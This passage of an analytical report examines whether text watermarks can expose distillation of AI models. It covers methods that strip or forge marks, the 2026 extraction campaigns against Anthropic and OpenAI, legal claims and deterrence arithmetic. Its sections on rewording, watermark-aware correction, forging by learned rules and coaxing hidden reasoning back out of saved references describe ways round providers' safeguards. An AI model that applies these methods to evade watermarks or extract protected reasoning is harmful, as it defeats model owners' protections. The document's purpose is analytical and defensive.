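An imitator who trains a model on several companies' outputs can make each company's mark harder to detect. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from a teacher with a green-list mark and 100,000 from one with SynthID-Text, both with one-token contexts. The p-value for the green list rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the one for SynthID-Text rose from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. As they added more teachers with different keys and kept the total amount of data the same, each mark became harder to find, while the student's scores stayed about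 level.

An owner who has kept the answers it gave to the suspect's account can counter dilution by feeding those answers to the suspect's model or giving it the same prompts. With such records, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ with open weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ with black-box access, although only 1% of the training data was watermarked.

Detection also depends on how thoroughly the student trains. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, with a number called the rank setting how many. The main experiments in *Watermark Basins* used a rank of 512, at which the gradient test caught every student in this comparison. At a rank of 16, it caught 16%. Ranks of 64 or less are common, so the main results may overstate how often the test catches imitators who train at low ranks.

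### Rewording, compression and later training

An imitator can also change the data before training, or the student model afterwards. The table gives results from *Watermark Basins* for three-token contexts and a 1% false-positive rate. Without these changes, the gradient test detected 95% to 100% of the students. The last column shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Gradient test | Token count | Accuracy |
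|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rewording of the data | 70% | 5% | at least +8 |
| Moderate rewording | 0% | 0% | at least +8 |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 99% | 7% | −0.7 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 25% | 1% | −25.3 |
| Removing the smallest 10% of weights | 94% | 8% | +6.6 |
| Further training on code and science | 1% | 3% | +2.4 |
| Further training on multilingual maths | 4% | 5% | +6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on school maths | 93% | 0% | +0.5 |
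| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 0% | −0.2 |

Rewording the teacher's solutions with another language model removed the evidence and made the students better at maths. The rewording model may have cleaned up the solutions, or its style may have suited the students, since they were all Qwen models. Each rewording result comes from only 20 students, but a fall from 100% to 0% is too large to be chance.

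Rounding the weights (quantization) and removing small ones (pruning) reduce the computing resources a model needs. Neither destroyed the mark unless it also ruined the student's performance. To explain this, the researchers trained one model on marked solutions and another on unmarked ones, and compared how each model's weights had changed from their starting values. They subtracted the change that the two had in common and called the rest the watermark direction. Moving the marked student's weights a short way along that direction removed the mark, but it survived when they moved the weights much further in the direction of learning maths. They call the region in which the mark survives a basin.

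Rounding the weights to 8 bits moved them three times as far in total as the further training on code and science did, but almost none of that movement was along the watermark direction. Rounding errors are unrelated to the key, so they scatter in all directions and barely change the student's word preferences.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers without showing it which words to use, so it is less likely to disturb those preferences. These runs also changed the weights 11 to 93 times less than the further training did, and each tested only 10 to 20 students. A laboratory that spends months on reinforcement learning would change its model far more, and the experiment doesn't show whether the mark would survive that.

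Training on clean text has the opposite effect because it teaches the student, token by token, to imitate text from another source. The new patterns mask the old ones in the student's answers, and an owner with black-box access can see only those answers. This took only 1,900 examples, as many as in the original copying, and the student's GSM8K accuracy rose. On Math-500, a harder set, accuracy fell by 2.6 points after training on code and science and rose by 4.3 points after training on multilingual maths.

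With open weights, the older token test still caught at least 95% of these students, but it replayed the exact solutions they had trained on. On other prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. *Watermark Basins* takes the high detection rate as a sign that the students never left the basin, but its appendix acknowledges that the result shows they have memorized the training solutions, not that the watermark survives in their weights.

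An earlier experiment gives better evidence that a mark can survive further training. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* took a student whose training data was 10% marked and trained it again on conversations written by people. The mark was weaker but still clear, with the p-value rising from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a test that used open weights and marked text the student had never seen.

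### Countermeasures aimed at the watermark

Pan and colleagues studied imitators who know that their training data is probably watermarked. They compared three kinds of countermeasure: rewording the training data in the ordinary way, rewording it to avoid the tokens that the watermark seems to favour, and correcting the trained student model's word choices as it generates text. For the second and third, the imitator must estimate the watermark's rules but doesn't need to know which watermark the owner uses.

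The p-values below are for 30,000 tokens of the student's text and one-token contexts. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10. The student scored 2.64 before it learned from the teacher. The MT-Bench figures are averages over both watermarks and three context lengths, and the last column shows how much of the improvement the student kept, as a share.

| Countermeasure | Green list | SynthID-Text | MT-Bench | Improvement kept |
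|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.10 | 100% |
| Ordinary rewording | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 3.16 | 35% |
| Steered rewording | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.71 | 5% |
| Correction while writing | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.02 | 94% |

Steered rewording removed the mark and nearly everything the student had gained. The correction kept almost all of the gain, and preparing it took 3.6 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with more than 30 for either kind of rewording. Pan and colleagues explain that a student's knowledge depends on all the preceding text, while a watermark depends only on the last few tokens. A correction based on those tokens therefore leaves the knowledge mostly intact.

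Their own figures suggest that some of the watermark survives the correction, although they say the correction thoroughly eliminates it. For the green list, the p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, as it would if a small, constant bias remained. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give about 2 × 10⁻⁵, although a slight bias in the key itself may explain part of the trend. An owner with the student's weights could also run the student without the correction.

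Ordinary rewording may be the more serious problem. It removed most of what Pan's students had learned, probably because the rewording tool, Dipper, wrote worse text than the teacher. But the students in *Watermark Basins* improved after learning from solutions reworded by a newer model. Mathematics may be a special case, because an imitator can check the final answers and discard bad solutions. Pan and colleagues tested general questions in English, with students of 1 and 7 billion parameters, so neither experiment shows how much less a large, general-purpose model would learn from reworded text today.

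### Forged marks

Anyone who can estimate a watermark's rules can also use them to write marked text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) learned the rules of several watermarks by querying a marked model. They could then forge or remove the marks for less than $50, with an average success rate of more than 80%.

Later methods need less knowledge of the watermark. *DITTO* (2025) compares a student model before and after training on the teacher's marked answers. This reveals enough of the inherited pattern to make a different model's text look like the teacher's. *RLSpoofer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to forge marks, without access to the watermark's design or its detector.

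A forger can also change the meaning of a genuine marked answer by editing a few words. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) considers this less of a threat than forgery by learned rules, because the forger needs a new answer from the original model every time and can't get one on a subject the model refuses to discuss.

Most of this research is about blaming a company for text it didn't produce, but forgery could also make an innocent developer look guilty of copying. Someone could learn an owner's watermarking rules, write a large amount of marked text and publish it as a free training dataset. A developer who uses the dataset may end up with a model that tests positive for the owner's watermark, even though it contains nothing from the owner's model. The forged text would have to be a large part of the training data, which is possible when a fine-tuning set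 is small. Gu and colleagues ask more broadly whether anyone should use watermarks to blame a specific model.

An owner could also cheat by trying thousands of keys after seeing the suspect's answers and presenting the best one. About one random key in 1,000 will outrank 999 decoys on any model that copied nothing. To rule this out, the owner would have to show that it fixed the key before it sold the answers, for example by depositing a sealed copy with a third party.

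Longer contexts make forgery harder. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, found that rules learned from a collection of marked text could forge most texts when the watermark used two-token contexts, but at most 3% when it used three-token contexts. A forger sees each longer context too rarely to learn its rule, and the same rarity keeps students from inheriting such marks. Three tokens may be a reasonable compromise, because the gradient test detected 45% of students at that length.

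Other replies try to recognise forgeries. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* proposes statistical tests to tell forged marks from genuine ones. Milis and colleagues propose using two keys, each of which marks about half of the tokens. The owner publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. Someone who edits a text until the public detector flags it raises only the public score, so the owner looks at the difference

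T = S(public) − S(private),

which averages zero in genuine text. To judge whether T is too large, the owner takes the difference for each token, flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the total comes out at least as high.

This test catches many forgeries but not the most careful ones. When the public detector showed a score for every token, forgers who stopped before the imbalance became obvious still got up to 45% of their texts past both tests. A detector that returned only yes or no gave them almost no help. The two-key test also misses forgeries based on rules learned from marked text, because these forgeries imitate both keys equally well.

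Cryptographic signatures could in principle prevent forgery, but Milis and colleagues conclude that no current design is fast, publicly checkable and able to survive editing. Signatures would also be of little use against imitators. A student that inherits a watermark writes marked text without the key, as a forger does, so a mark that nobody could reproduce would not pass to students either. The owner needs a bias too faint to forge convincingly in a single text but detectable across a million tokens of a student's answers.

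## 2026: Watermarks in use, and whether they deter extraction

Text watermarks are now in everyday use, but companies adopted them for reasons unrelated to imitators. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI providers to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Free Press Journal. About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. The signatories to the code's section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Search Engine Journal.

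### What the companies mark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, the method Google uses in Gemini. To choose each word, the watermark uses a key and a few preceding words in place of a random number. In its own tests, Anthropic saw no effect on content, creativity or readability.

Anthropic says it marks text to comply with the AI Act, and doesn't mention imitators. It marks text worldwide only because it can't yet reliably limit the mark to one region.

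Some of the mark's limits would matter in a test for copying. It works poorly on short texts. It is also generally weaker in code than in some other kinds of text, and coding is one of the abilities that imitators most want. The mark contains no information about the customer, so it could not identify the account that collected the answers.

Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists another gap. Text from six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes the temperature or either of two other settings that control randomness. An imitator could therefore get text with little or no watermark from those models by changing one setting.

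Outsiders can't easily judge how well a student model would learn Claude's watermark. The Free Press Journal notes that Anthropic has not published the technical details, and "a few" preceding words could mean two or five. Pan and colleagues found that students clearly inherited SynthID-Text when it used one preceding token as context, but they detected nothing by counting tokens when it used two.

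OpenAI has signed the same code, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermarks were mainly for images and audio in August. OpenAI had dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it did so. If only one company marks its text, it may lose customers to companies that don't. A legal duty on all of them should prevent this.

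No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses a text watermark to test rivals' models.

### The extraction campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger campaigns. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each laboratory.

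| Laboratory | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

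Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly got access through resellers that run thousands of accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic's evidence came from records of those accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it traced some to individual researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers behave the same way.

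OpenAI published its own case on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw the first activity on July 1. By July 24 and 25 it was seeing 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28, when it stopped the campaign, 15,000 users were involved. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

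On September 8 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency backed the accusations in a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024.

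The accused companies have said little in public, so most of the public account comes from their accusers. The three named in February had apparently not answered requests for comment when TechInformed published its report, and Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but printed no reply.

### What a watermark could have added

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited a watermark as evidence. Anthropic could hardly have done so, because it began to mark Claude's text in August, after all the exchanges in the table had taken place.

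Account records show who sent which prompts, but they are weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the exchanges to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models, but an outsider cannot check this from a list of accounts. A watermark in the finished model would be separate evidence that it was trained on Claude's text.

Future cases of this kind would suit a watermark test unusually well. Some of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so the owner could run the suspect model directly. The owner would also have records of many of the answers it gave to the suspected accounts and could run them through that model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a test with both kinds of access detected a student model even when only 1% of its training data was watermarked.

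But an imitator can use a teacher model without picking up its watermark. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, producing grades it could then use for reinforcement learning. A student model trained that way learns which of its own answers are good, but it isn't trained on the teacher's wording, so it doesn't inherit the teacher's word choices.

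A test can also find the watermark in the answers of a company that never trained on watermarked outputs. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of something similar. If a company did this now, anyone who tested its API would find Claude's watermark at full strength, whatever the company's own model had learned. The watermark's owner could rule out forwarding by running the company's model from downloaded weights and testing that output instead.

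A company may also train on outputs that others collected. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from intermediaries that people used to reach Claude. A positive watermark test on a model trained on those records would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the company had opened any false accounts.

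### What an owner could claim in court

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, since the terms of service forbid using a model's answers to build a competitor. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A laboratory that bought its data from a vendor may never have accepted the owner's terms, and one that used a reseller could argue that it hadn't either.

Copyright is a weak basis for a legal claim over copied outputs. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so it doesn't cover an answer written entirely by a model, and providers' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the output. Anthropic says its watermark shows nothing about who owns a text.

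Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has kept secret. Model owners would have difficulty arguing this for answers they sell to the public, but could argue it more easily for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which Anthropic and OpenAI now hide from customers. An owner could watermark this hidden reasoning with a separate key. If a rival's model carried that watermark, the rival couldn't plausibly explain it as ordinary chatbot text from the web, because customers aren't supposed to receive the reasoning.

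In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant argues that legal claims over training on a model's outputs are weak, and that the dispute depends on how the imitator got access. The US agencies similarly called distillation a legitimate technique and objected to the misuse of accounts, the use of intermediaries and the evasion of the providers' controls. Account records, unlike a watermark, are direct evidence of all three, so watermarking helps least with the claims that are strongest in law.

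He et al. expected their visible word swaps to help persuade a judge, but the marks now in use leave no telltale words to show one. The owner would have to call an expert witness, and the other side's expert would want to examine the key, which the owner needs to keep secret. A court could limit access to it, but the owner would still have to trust its rival's expert with the key.

Anthropic's support page also describes a detected mark as a signal that is "not fully conclusive". A defendant's lawyer would probably quote this, even though it refers to single documents, where Claude might only have corrected the spelling, and not to a million tokens from a suspect model.

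### How large a penalty would have to be

A watermark does nothing to stop the copying itself, so it protects the owner only if imitators expect to pay for it later. Suppose an imitator gains G from copying. The owner detects the copying with probability d, and a court or regulator then imposes a penalty F with probability e. An imitator who cares only about money will be deterred if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

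d · e · F > G, or F > G / (d · e).

The gradient test in *Watermark Basins* detected 45% of student models with three-token contexts. Nobody knows how often a court or regulator would act on such a result. If one acted in 10% of detected cases, the penalty would have to exceed about 22 times the gain, or 1/(0.45 × 0.10), to deter copying. For an imitator who saved $10 million, that means a penalty of more than $222 million.

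| Detection | Enforcement | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 22 |
| 45% | 50% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |
| 1.3% (counting tokens) | 10% | 769 |

Better detection alone isn't enough to deter extraction. Even with a perfect test, if enforcement stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to be ten times the copier's gain.

Courts seldom award such multiples. Damages for breach of contract normally cover the owner's loss. US trade-secret law lets a court award up to three times the damages if the theft was deliberate. If the damages before tripling equal the imitator's gain, d · e must be more than one-third. With 45% detection, a court would have to punish about three-quarters of the imitators the owner caught.

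The 45% figure is optimistic because it comes from small models trained only on watermarked maths solutions, with a different watermark from Claude's. When the researchers moderately reworded the solutions before training, the test detected none of the student models. Penalties would not deter an imitator who was sure of escaping detection this way.

However, a watermark can supplement other evidence. Suppose account records alone would expose 60% of imitators, and a watermark test would independently catch 45%. Together they would catch 78%, and at 10% enforcement the penalty needed to deter copying would fall from 17 times the gain to 13 times. The watermark would add most where account records are of little use, such as when an imitator buys the data from a vendor.

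A company can also lose customers or access to foreign technology without a court case. But exposure doesn't seem to have deterred the laboratories that Anthropic named in February. Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot were both much higher in September, though the true increase is uncertain because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic.

### Making the answers harder to collect

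Preventing extraction doesn't depend on a court. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports that early evidence shows a fall of around 90% to 99% in the data harvested by distillers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the fall was in the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so the figure doesn't mean that imitators collected 90% fewer ordinary answers.

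A model's reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October measures, Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

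The summaries gave partial protection. They reduced the student's improvement by about two-fifths if it had scored 60% before training, or by about four-fifths if it had scored 70%, so it still learned something from them in either case.

新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes a similar comparison by OpenAI. Student models trained on a model's original reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on the summaries and final answers that users see.

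Imitators have found ways around the summaries. With each answer, Claude's API returned a coded reference to the full reasoning so that Claude could continue from it in the next turn. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. The operators of the campaign against OpenAI used a similar method to get the model to write out encrypted content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they did not break the encryption itself.

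Anthropic's response has several parts:

- With "preserved thinking", customers can't edit the part of a conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, which was a common way of getting Claude to reveal it. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 this applies only to API accounts created since August 31, while for Fable 5.2 it applies to all of them, as Anthropic explains in its instructions to developers.
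- Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of request, block attempts to extract reasoning. They catch requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, for example. 许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.
- Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

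新智元 reports that OpenAI also bans thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, often whole networks at a time.

The 90% to 99% reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, which excludes any extraction it failed to notice. Some of the copying may also have moved elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The reduction across the whole industry could be much smaller than at Anthropic.

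Successful prevention can also make a watermark harder to detect. Suppose 75% of an imitator's training data comes from the marked teacher, a share at which the gradient test worked well. If the owner blocks 90% of that collection and the imitator replaces the lost data with unmarked data, the marked share falls to 7.5%. The test detected no student models even at 10%. The owner still benefits, and would rather lose the evidence than the data, but the benefits of prevention and watermarking aren't additive.

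### Answers that teach badly

An owner could also change the answers so that they still help customers but make poor training data, as Wallace and colleagues tried to do with translations. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for honest customers. Summaries of reasoning are a mild form of this, since they leave out steps that a student model would need.

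Researchers have also tried changing a reasoning model's steps while keeping the final answer correct. A student model trained on these steps then learns to reason poorly.

Some of these defences fail if the imitator follows the copying with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and code, a program can check whether an answer is right, so the imitator doesn't need good reasoning from the teacher at every step. The student tries many solutions and the training rewards those that work, so the student can unlearn the bad habits while keeping the useful knowledge. In *Watermark Basins*, by contrast, short runs of reinforcement learning left the inherited watermark almost intact. An owner who expects imitators to use reinforcement learning therefore has some reason to prefer a watermark to sabotage.

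### Who else pays

A watermark does little harm to honest customers if it works as Anthropic describes. The main exception is people who use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing. A detector may report that Claude was involved, and a careless reader may conclude that Claude wrote the text.

The preventive measures are more of a burden. Customers can no longer read the full reasoning, which some would use to check an answer. Some developers have to change their software to work with preserved thinking. If the classifiers' error rate of up to 0.1% applies to individual requests, the classifiers could block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests, and customers still pay for blocked requests. Anthropic can also require customers to prove their identity when it suspects abuse. When a company bans a whole network of accounts, it may also ban people who only bought access through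 a reseller in that network.

许 reports that Anthropic has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose business amounted to trillions of tokens. A model owner short of money might keep serving these customers and rely on a watermark to prove the copying later, although the deterrence calculation suggests that this would not be worth it.

Small developers may have the most to lose from watermark evidence. A start-up with a few employees might settle or withdraw its model because it couldn't afford an expert to contest the p-value. A large model owner holds the key, designs the test, chooses whom to accuse and competes with the accused. Its interests can also go beyond the case. Anthropic, for instance, argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. This doesn't make an accusation false, but it is a reason for someone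 else to check the evidence, particularly because a real statistical trace can come from public text that the developer collected in good faith.

Independent testing would reduce this risk. A neutral laboratory that already held the owner's key could run the test on the suspect model and on comparable models. The EU code already leads companies to share detectors with outsiders. Anthropic offers detector access to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, among others, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude outputs. A developer accused of copying Claude doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, so it might have to ask a researcher or a court to repeat the test.
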